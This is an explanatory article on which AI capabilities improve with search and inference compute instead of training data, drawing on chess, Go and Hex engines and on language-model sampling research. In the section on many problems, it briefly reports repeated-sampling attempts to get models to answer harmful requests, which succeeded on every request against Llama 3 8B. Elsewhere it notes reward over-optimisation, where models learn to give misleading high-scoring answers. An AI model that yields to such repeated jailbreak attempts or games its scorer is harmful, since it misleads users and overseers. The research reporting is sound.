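# Which AI capabilities grow with search and inference compute instead of training data

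## What it means for a skill to grow with computing instead of data

Developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system better at a task by giving it more examples, collected from people or from the world, or by letting it do more computation. Through most of AI's history, data and computation have grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Chess is the clearest exception. Chess programs overtook the best human players by computing more, and some recent ones learn without any human games. If other skills behave the same way, anyone who can pay for enough computing can have them, whereas a skill that depends on scarce data is available only to those who can get that data.

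The usual starting point for this subject is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay. It concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation beat methods into which researchers build their own understanding of a subject. The essay names two such general methods, search and learning. Search means producing many candidate moves, steps or answers and using a test or an estimate to choose which to keep. IBM's Deep Blue used search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs reached that level about twenty years later, after researchers combined search with self-play, in which a system learns from games against copies of itself.

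Sutton's essay contrasts computing with human expertise, though, and covers data much less. In its speech recognition example, the winning systems used more computation but also learned from huge training sets of recorded speech. Only the board games support the narrower claim that computing can substitute for training data.

### Three inputs in one game

Three inputs can make a chess program stronger. The first is data taken from people or the world, such as records of human games. The second is training compute, the computation that developers use once to build the program. The third is inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, the computation that the finished program uses on each move. Games that the program plays against itself (self-play) count as training compute, even though they fill a database just as human games would, because generating them takes only machine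 time.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, built a chess program without using human games, following DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned from games it played against itself using search. Braun started with a small neural network set to random values, which played 3.25 million games against itself in 2.5 days on one rented machine with eight graphics processors. The rental cost $43.20, excluding the experiments that led to the final recipe. The trained network had an Elo rating of 1,658 when it played the move it rated highest, without searching ahead. (Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about three quarters of the points.) That strength came from training compute, apart from the rules and a board encoding that Braun designed.

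Braun then kept the network unchanged and let it search before moving. A single search follows one line of play until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined, and the network estimates which player is better off there.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
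| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network had no further training between rows, so the whole rise of 1,593 points comes from inference compute. The largest budget takes an estimated five seconds or less per move on a consumer graphics card. Each rating is based on 100 games against a fixed version of the engine Stockfish and could be off by about 50 points either way, which is small compared with the gains.

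According to the 2022 survey *Neural Networks for Chess*, training on human expert games should produce a strong engine in much less time than trial and error would, but such games contain no superhuman moves to learn. Search can still take a program beyond the level of its examples. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes CrazyAra, an engine for a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. It learned from 569,537 human games and, with search added, beat the 2017 world champion four games to one. The champion's rating was more than 400 points above that of the average player in the training set. Search probably accounts for much of the difference, since a network that only copies human games is unlikely to outplay the people who played them by so much.

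A dataset can also contain the results of earlier computation. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 10 million chess games, using 15 billion move and position values computed by Stockfish, a search program. The network reached grandmaster level against humans in fast online chess without any search, with a rating of 2,895. (Ratings from that site and Braun's are on different scales.) This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger or slower system. Here it let the network use what Stockfish had found by searching, without doing the search itself.

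The inputs substitute for one another only up to a point. Braun distilled the main network into a student with 13.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). With 100,000 searches per move, the student reached 2,873, slightly below the full network's result with 1,000. Each of the student's searches took less computing, but nowhere near a hundred times less, so it used more computing per move. The balance between the inputs has also changed over the years. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) place Deep Blue, which examined over one hundred million positions a second using hand-written rules, among the early systems that spent most of their computing during play. They also point out that training is largely a one-time expense, while inference costs recur with every use.

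### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of performance against computing usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the computing by the same factor, most often ten. Suppose a system gains 10 points on some test with every tenfold increase. Its results then lie on a straight line, and the line looks like steady progress. Yet 10 points cost ten times the original computing, 20 points a hundred times, and 30 points a thousand times. With C for the computing and C₀ for the starting amount:

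gain in points = 10 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Doubling the computing is worth 3 points anywhere on that line. The name for this pattern is logarithmic returns.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord warned against misreading such charts. Most people know logarithmic charts from Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Those charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and looks slower than it is. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes progress look better than it is, because compute must rise exponentially to produce constant gains. Ord calls this the characteristic signature of brute force, though he allows that refined methods can also require exponentially more compute.

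Braun's chess ratings keep rising with more search, but the curve flattens even on a logarithmic chart. In a separate test with budgets between 200 and 1,600 searches, each doubling added about 81 points. Over the last tenfold step in the table, the gain averaged about 41 points per doubling.

On tests with a maximum score, the curve bends for another reason. No system can solve more than 100% of the problems, so the full curve is shaped like a stretched S, and Ord notes that it looks roughly straight only between about 20% and 80%. A flat stretch near the top may mean that the test has run out of hard problems. A flat stretch at 40% is more informative because it suggests a plateau, the point past which more inference compute adds almost nothing under a given test procedure.

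Better methods can move such a curve in several ways, some more valuable than others. A method that gets the same result with a third of the computing shifts the whole curve to the left. In the example above, that is a single gain of just under 5 points, and the next 30 points still take a thousand times as much computing. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this criticism of algorithmic progress in AI generally, that it lowers the constant factor but leaves the exponential unchanged. A method that doubles the slope helps far more, since 30 points then take about 32 times as much computing instead of 1,000. Chess programmers got an improvement of that kind from alpha-beta pruning, which halves the exponent in the computing a search needs by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. A method can also raise the plateau. Still, repeated shifts to the left add up. On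 Ord's estimates from early 2025, better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut costs about fourfold a year, which would reduce them by a factor of about 1,000 in five years.

### The same inputs in a language model

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, whose abilities come directly from human data. Reinforcement learning usually comes next, which trains the model by trial and reward instead of imitation. The model attempts a problem, something judges the answer, and training makes whatever led to a good answer more likely. The model generates these attempts itself, so they count as training compute, as self-play does in chess.

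Inference compute is the computing used to run the finished model. The model can use it to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning, make many separate attempts, or run as a team of copies, and researchers measure this compute in tokens. Reinforcement learning and choosing among many attempts both need a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate answer. A verifier can be the rules of chess, a program that checks proofs, a suite of software tests, a person, or a laboratory measurement.

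Researchers disagree about whether a unit of training compute improves performance as much as a unit of inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, shares much of Ord's view but argues that the ratio rests on limited data. The effects of training and inference compute are also hard to separate. As Epoch AI reads Ord, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so part of the apparent gain from inference comes from training. The 10,000 figure is best taken as a rough indication that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

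Comparisons between models can mislead in a similar way. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, a chart showed it scoring far above its predecessor, o1, on a set of visual puzzles. Ord observed in the Forethought essay that the two never ran at the same cost, and that o3 at its highest setting used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 at its lowest. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles. Readers could not tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more inference compute.

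### What makes a skill chess-like

A chess-like skill, in the sense used from here on, is one that keeps improving over many multiplications of computing, with little new data from people or the world. The computing may go into training or into inference. Four conditions are worth testing against the evidence:

1. A cheap and accurate verifier exists. Without one, a system that produces a thousand answers has no good way to pick the right one or to learn from it.
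2. A simulator or a closed set of rules lets the system try things out without waiting for the world. Braun's network could play 3.25 million games in 2.5 days because a chess game needs nothing outside the machine.
3. There is room above present performance. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is a draw, and a faster computer cannot improve on it.
4. Gains continue over many multiplications of computing, and do not stop after the first few.

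*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" isn't literal here, since verifiability has no unit of measurement. More usefully, the essay points out that people can make a task easier to verify. For example, a website that sets programming exercises prepares the test cases in advance, so checking each solution takes almost no effort.

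A verifier and a simulator often come together, as in chess, but not always. The result of next year's election will be an excellent verifier for a forecast, but nobody can run the election a million times to practise forecasting it.

The definition requires continued gains, which are found by measuring, while the verifier, the simulator and the headroom are possible explanations for the result. There is no agreed number of times computing must be multiplied to settle whether a skill qualifies. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) doubled the thinking time of Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which each player sees only part of the board, eight times in a row. Each version played thousands of games against the one with half its time. The version with more time scored about 56% after each of the first three doublings and about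 52% after each of the last three. The gain fell from roughly 45 Elo points per doubling to 16 over a 256-fold increase in thinking time. A skill with shrinking gains like these still qualifies, but someone who saw only the first three doublings would overestimate the later gains.

A plateau may also reflect a limit of the model rather than the skill. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, considers what happens when a language model gets more computing for a task than it ever used on one in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task may gain nothing from a million, and Tillman thinks this was true of the early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Or it may keep improving, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. According to Tillman, AI companies began to master this only within the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in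 some fields. If so, an experiment from 2024 or early 2025 in which extra computing stopped helping is weak evidence that the skill itself has stopped improving with computing.

Unlike Braun's network, which started from random numbers, a language model starts from what *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes as massive amounts of human-generated data, with expert examples and human preferences added afterwards. In any language model result, "little data" can therefore only mean little additional data for the skill in question. A model that learns to prove theorems by trial and error against a proof checker has very likely read the textbooks first, so we can't tell from its later progress how far computing would have taken it without them. The size of this head start also varies, because people have written a great deal about some skills and hardly anything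 about others.

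## Theory: why search can replace data and where it stops

Search can replace training data when there is a way to recognise a correct answer, because more attempts can make up for a lower success rate per attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and more training examples would raise that to once in a hundred. By simple probability, letting the original model try ten times as often gives about the same chance of finding a correct answer.

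### Repeated attempts at one problem

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, 1,000 attempts give a coverage of about 63%, and 10,000 give over 99.9%. When p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on p times k, so a model that is ten times less likely to succeed on each attempt needs about ten times as many attempts for the same coverage.

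Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, take this reasoning to its extreme. Given a verifier, a program that had never studied mathematics could find any existing proof by trying every possible text in turn. The time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof, which makes the method hopeless in practice. Training data, on this view, affects how fast a system finds an answer and not whether it can. Their theorem gives the largest possible speed-up:

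log₂(speed-up) = bits of information that the training data share with the solution

Under the theorem, each shared bit can at best halve the search, so a million times more brute-force search makes up for only about 20 bits of data. That is less than a computer normally uses to store three letters, though the 20 bits would have to be the right ones.

### A verifier that makes mistakes

Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, with p = 0.001 as before. In 100,000 attempts, the model produces about 100 correct answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all the correct answers and about 999 of the wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. The first accepted answer also has about a 9% chance of being right, however many attempts the model is allowed.

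Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Suppose the verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. One attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). After k attempts,

chance of ending with a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

The second factor is the coverage formula applied to acceptance, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The first factor, a / s, is a ceiling that more attempts cannot raise.

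| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Success if the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

The columns agree up to ten attempts, so a small trial does not reveal the ceiling. Iyengar fitted a standard growth curve to results from 32 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming problems, using a simulated imperfect verifier. The curve's predictions for up to 8,192 attempts were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

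Rejecting correct answers does less harm. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half the correct ones, the model needs about twice as many attempts. But false acceptances have to be rare compared with p. To raise the ceiling in this example to 90%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 9,000. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, where p is smaller.

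Checking each answer twice often helps less than it could because the verifier's mistakes are not independent. If they were, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers would accept only one in 10,000 on both checks. But a fixed test suite normally returns the same verdict every time, and language models used as judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of them had been accepted by at least six of eight such judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict barely changed success on these problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote removed a quarter of the false acceptances, and success rose by 4.8 points when the model made 64 attempts per question.

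### Many problems at once

With a perfect verifier, the chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Averages over a whole test behave differently. Take a test whose problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

so 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. A single problem with p = 0.5 would survive nine attempts only 0.2% of the time. The easy problems go quickly, and after that nearly all the failures come from problems with a tiny p.

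This is a power law, in which multiplying the attempts by a constant divides the failures by a constant. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the negative logarithm of average coverage after k attempts falls as k⁻ᶜ if and only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to pᶜ⁻¹. This negative logarithm is roughly the share of problems left unsolved, once that share is small. The even spread above has c = 1. With c = 0.3, many more problems have success rates near zero, and ten times the attempts only halve the failures.

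Such crowding appeared in results from mathematics problems and from repeated attempts to make commercial models answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was an exception. Every harmful request got through within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible cases, and failures fell faster than any power law.

An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what search will achieve. In Iyengar's data, the same Llama model solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that putting an average success rate into the coverage formula can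 only overstate the result. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that models also write longer answers to hard problems, so counting attempts understates the compute those problems use.

Resampling works even less well on a mixture of easy and hard problems when the verifier is imperfect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models a test in which 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values come from a small Llama model's results on programming exercises. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right about 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because most of the remaining problems are hard. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from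 a right one, it is best to stop after two attempts, even with unlimited compute.

The same thing can spoil training data. Developers often sample many solutions and train on those that pass a check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) notes that heavy sampling makes a very hard problem more likely to yield at least one passing solution, correct or not.

### Looking several moves ahead

A chess program does not make complete, separate attempts. It explores a tree of possible continuations. If every position offers b moves, there are b positions after one move, b² after two and bᵈ after d. The last layer is larger than all the earlier ones together, so looking d moves ahead costs about bᵈ evaluations. With C evaluations to spend, a program can therefore look ahead about

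d = log C / log b

moves. Taking 30 as a rough number of legal moves in chess, a million evaluations reach four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. The fifth costs 30 times as much. If each extra move of depth adds about the same playing strength, that would explain the logarithmic returns in chess.

Knowledge reduces b, the number of moves searched in each position. If a trained network can narrow each position to three moves that usually include the best one, the same million evaluations reach more than 12 moves ahead. By comparison, a computer ten times as fast would add less than one move to the original search. The data or earlier compute used to train the network also increases the number of moves that each later tenfold increase in speed adds.

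If a verifier can judge unfinished work, the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the argument. A model that gets each step of a 20-step argument right half the time will get the whole argument right about once in a million attempts. If the verifier checks each step before the model continues, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) develops this idea for learned verifiers. The model must have at least some minimum chance of taking a correct next step from every correct partial argument it produces, so the method fails if the model would never take one of the necessary steps.

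### The gap between producing and checking an answer

Search is a useful substitute for data only where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. Anyone can check a completed grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but filling in a large grid can take a very long search. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly NP, and the class of problems that can be solved quickly P. Most believe that NP is larger.

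The difference also affects how much data a system needs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that when the rule for checking answers is simpler than the rule for producing them, a model should need fewer examples to learn to check. A developer with little data might then do best to train a verifier on it and use search and reinforcement learning to produce answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports part of this. In its experiment, a small language model learned to check round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once, without having to learn to construct them.

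Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement. A model generates many answers, a verifier (often the same model) scores them, and a filter keeps those with good scores. Then

generation-verification gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved small sudokus 9% of the time, and filtering its own answers added 17 percentage points. Smaller models gained almost nothing, so checking answers also required a capable model. The largest model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering added less than one point at every model size, because a model that cannot recall a fact usually cannot recognise it either.

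Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify this in *The Future of Facts*. They trained open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed as they saw more examples. GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the score of a 2013 basketball game, it was right half the time, but it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. This leaves some room for search to help with facts that a model half remembers. But training data creates and then closes this gap, and compute does not seem to replace the data, since more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to factual accuracy in GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.

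Training a model on its own output can also close its generation-verification gap. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models had generated and filtered themselves. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, so the models solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts at each. Self-play in chess has an advantage because the rules determine the correct result of every finished game, however strong the players become.

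### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Many systems without a yes-or-no verifier use a method called best-of-n, in which they generate n answers, score each one and submit the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves a model from its starting behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-n is than the original model to give an answer, averaged over the answers best-of-n gives.

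To calculate it, rank all the answers the model might give by score, as a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so if there are no ties

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this distance is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows only with the logarithm of the compute. Since the density is never more than n, best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was. For example, picking from 1,000 answers can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most one in a thousand.

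Within that distance, the result of a search depends heavily on which answers score highest. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 69% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but score above everything else. Best-of-n then succeeds when the n answers include a correct one and none of the misleading ones, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ. Success rises from 30% with one answer to 88% with ten, then falls to 37% with 100 and practically to zero with 1,000. This is over-optimisation, in which searching harder for a high score eventually selects answers that are scored wrongly. With a yes-or-no verifier, success on a single problem only levels off, but selecting by score can push it below the rate for one answer.

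Iyengar shows that, as n grows, the success rate approaches the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, which may be better or worse than the average. Both outcomes occur with real scores. One scoring system picked correct answers to 86–93% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but only about 43% on GPQA, below the 46–49% achieved with a single verdict from a language model judge. Reinforcement learning against a faulty score carries the same risk without the logarithmic limit, because training can in principle lead a model to give misleading high-scoring answers every time.

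### Facts that search cannot supply

Information theory has a result called the data processing inequality, which says that no processing of a record can increase what the record reveals about something else. Let W be an unmeasured fact about the world, D everything contained in the model and the verifier, and Y whatever a search produces from them. Then, writing I for shared information,

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

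If D contains nothing about W, then Y is a guess, no matter how long the search ran.

Taken too broadly, this kind of argument would also prove that AlphaZero learned nothing, since it started from the short rules of a game and a short algorithm. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this paradox to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could deduce perfect chess play from the rules immediately, but an observer with limited computing power has to work out the consequences, and the results are new information to it. The paper proposes a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a limited observer can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it. Search can therefore produce a great deal of usable knowledge, as long as that knowledge follows from what the model and verifier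 already contain.

For example, a model could list all of the roughly 300 million possible results of a Mega Millions draw, which gives it a coverage of 100%, but it couldn't pick out the right one without a record of the draw, and then the information would come from the record. In science, it is often less clear whether search can replace data. The properties of a molecule follow in principle from known physics, so search could find them, but the calculation may be so large that measuring them is the only practical option.

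A model with tools can add a fact that nobody had, but only by making a new observation, for instance with a laboratory instrument or a live experiment. *RLSR* (2025), on models that judge their own answers during training, lists several other tools that make checking easier: running code, comparing results with reference datasets, and using physics engines. Running code is more computing, a reference dataset is data that someone already had to collect, and a physics engine works out the consequences of equations that people have already tested.

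A system with instruments can learn things that weren't in its training data, but its measurements are new data, which take time and money to collect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the system needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Checking them takes 12 minutes at one second each, but almost two years in a laboratory that runs one day-long experiment at a time. More computing can help by choosing better experiments, which raises p, and more laboratories can work in parallel. The skill still depends on new measurements, though, so it can't improve through computing alone as chess can.

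### Where extra attempts help most

Extra attempts help most when a model is competent but not yet close to perfect. With a perfect verifier, the coverage formula gives the following results:

| Success rate of one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Making k attempts instead of one raises the success rate by (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With ten attempts, the gain peaks at about 70 percentage points, when p is about 23%. With 1,000 attempts, it peaks when p is about 0.7%, so larger budgets help most on harder problems. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

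When the verifier makes mistakes, the model must be more competent, because the ceiling falls as p approaches the rate of false acceptances. A model that checks its own work must be able both to produce correct answers and to recognize them. In Song and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers under nearly every checking method, even though some of those answers were correct. With the more reliable methods, the gain from filtering, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the compute used to train the model.

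Roberts and colleagues asked how developers should train a model that they intend to sample many times. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the same inference compute allows more attempts, but each attempt is weaker. They fitted their predictions to 106 small models on eight simple tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model than usual, trained on far more text for its size than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which did better than conventionally trained ones, though all had fewer than a billion parameters. In these experiments, planning for more search was a reason to use more training data per parameter, because the extra data raised the success rate of each attempt and repeated sampling increased the overall success rate further.

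## Experiments with board games

Board games have a perfect verifier and a simulator that takes little compute, so researchers can vary human data, training compute and inference compute more or less separately and see the effect of each.

### The AlphaZero loop

Early versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left the human games out. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with a neural network set to random values and repeated four steps:

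1. The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search improves on these probabilities. It runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play to a new position for the network to evaluate, as in Braun's program. At every step along the way, the search picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average evaluation found beyond that move so far. The other is a bonus proportional to p / (1 + N), where N counts earlier simulations through the move. The bonus favours moves with a high p at first and shrinks with each visit.
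3. The program chooses its move at random, with probabilities π that depend on how many simulations went through each move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the result z.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The improved network then goes back to step 1.

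Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 960 of the 1,600 simulations go through it. If π is the share of simulations, it is 60% for this move, so training raises the network's 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from a better guess and spends more of its simulations on good lines. This loop is a form of distillation in which the network learns from its own slower search. The results of finished games keep the estimates from drifting away from the rules.

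AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from an online Go server. The player trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but on DeepMind's hardware AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

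A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with none. Search therefore still added 2,130 points after 29 million games of training. This version also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also learned from human games and used hand-designed inputs.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so the trained network made up for a nearly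 900-fold difference in search speed. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. In Go, computing replaced human expertise as well as records of human games. Nobody had ever found successful hand-written rules for judging Go positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

### How strength grows with training compute

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the returns to this loop in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex suits the purpose because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Snapshots taken during training then played about 700 million games against one another. Jones set the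 zero of the rating scale at perfect play, which a program called MoHex achieves on boards of these sizes. The project used about 600 hours on consumer graphics cards.

On every board size, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards predicted those on larger boards well, and ratings never jumped suddenly, as they might after the discovery of a key idea.

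On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones compares this with a much simpler game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. In general,

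chance of winning = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the two players' compute. Perhaps a Hex player also has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player with the best strategy wins. That would make training in Hex a relative of repeated sampling, but Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give reason to doubt that the number is universal. They trained about 2,000 AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. Their formula raises each player's compute to a power α:

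chance of winning = C₁^α / (C₁^α + C₂^α)

This gives 400 × α Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. The random-number game has α = 1, but Jones's own slope implies a somewhat higher value, and Neumann and Gros found a much lower one.

| | α | Elo points per tenfold compute | Wins with double the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number game | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
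| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why the values differ. The difference may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied the number of layers and Neumann and Gros did not. In both of their games, as in Hex, the rise continued until the players were close to perfect.

More compute does not always help, however. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), checkers and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds) players trained with the same method improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that the training data caused the decline. Games of checkers and Oware tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so those positions appear unusually often in self-play. The larger networks became more accurate on these unimportant late positions and less accurate on the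 early ones that decide games. The limit of perfect play does not explain the decline, because Oware players trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

### Exchanging training for inference

Jones also varied how many positions the trained Hex players searched before each move, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the inference compute, until the search was down to a single position.

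At the Hex rate, about 50 times more training would match 100 times more inference, whereas Ord's estimate for language models is that this took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The two figures come from very different systems, and the Hex figure covers less than a thousandfold range of inference compute. Still, the comparison suggests that no single rate applies to all skills.

Jones had expected inference compute to be cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

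### Chess engines with less computing

In chess, unlike Hex on a small board, the maximum playing strength is unknown, and the returns to search shrink long before anyone can show that play is perfect. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeatedly matched Stockfish 8, a strong engine from 2016, against a copy with half its thinking time. The engine's rating fell by 1,399 points over twelve halvings.

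| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 268 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 182 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 114 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 88 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 32 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 17 |

The individual steps were noisier than these averages, but doubling the search budget added about 16 times as many points at the smallest budgets as at the largest.

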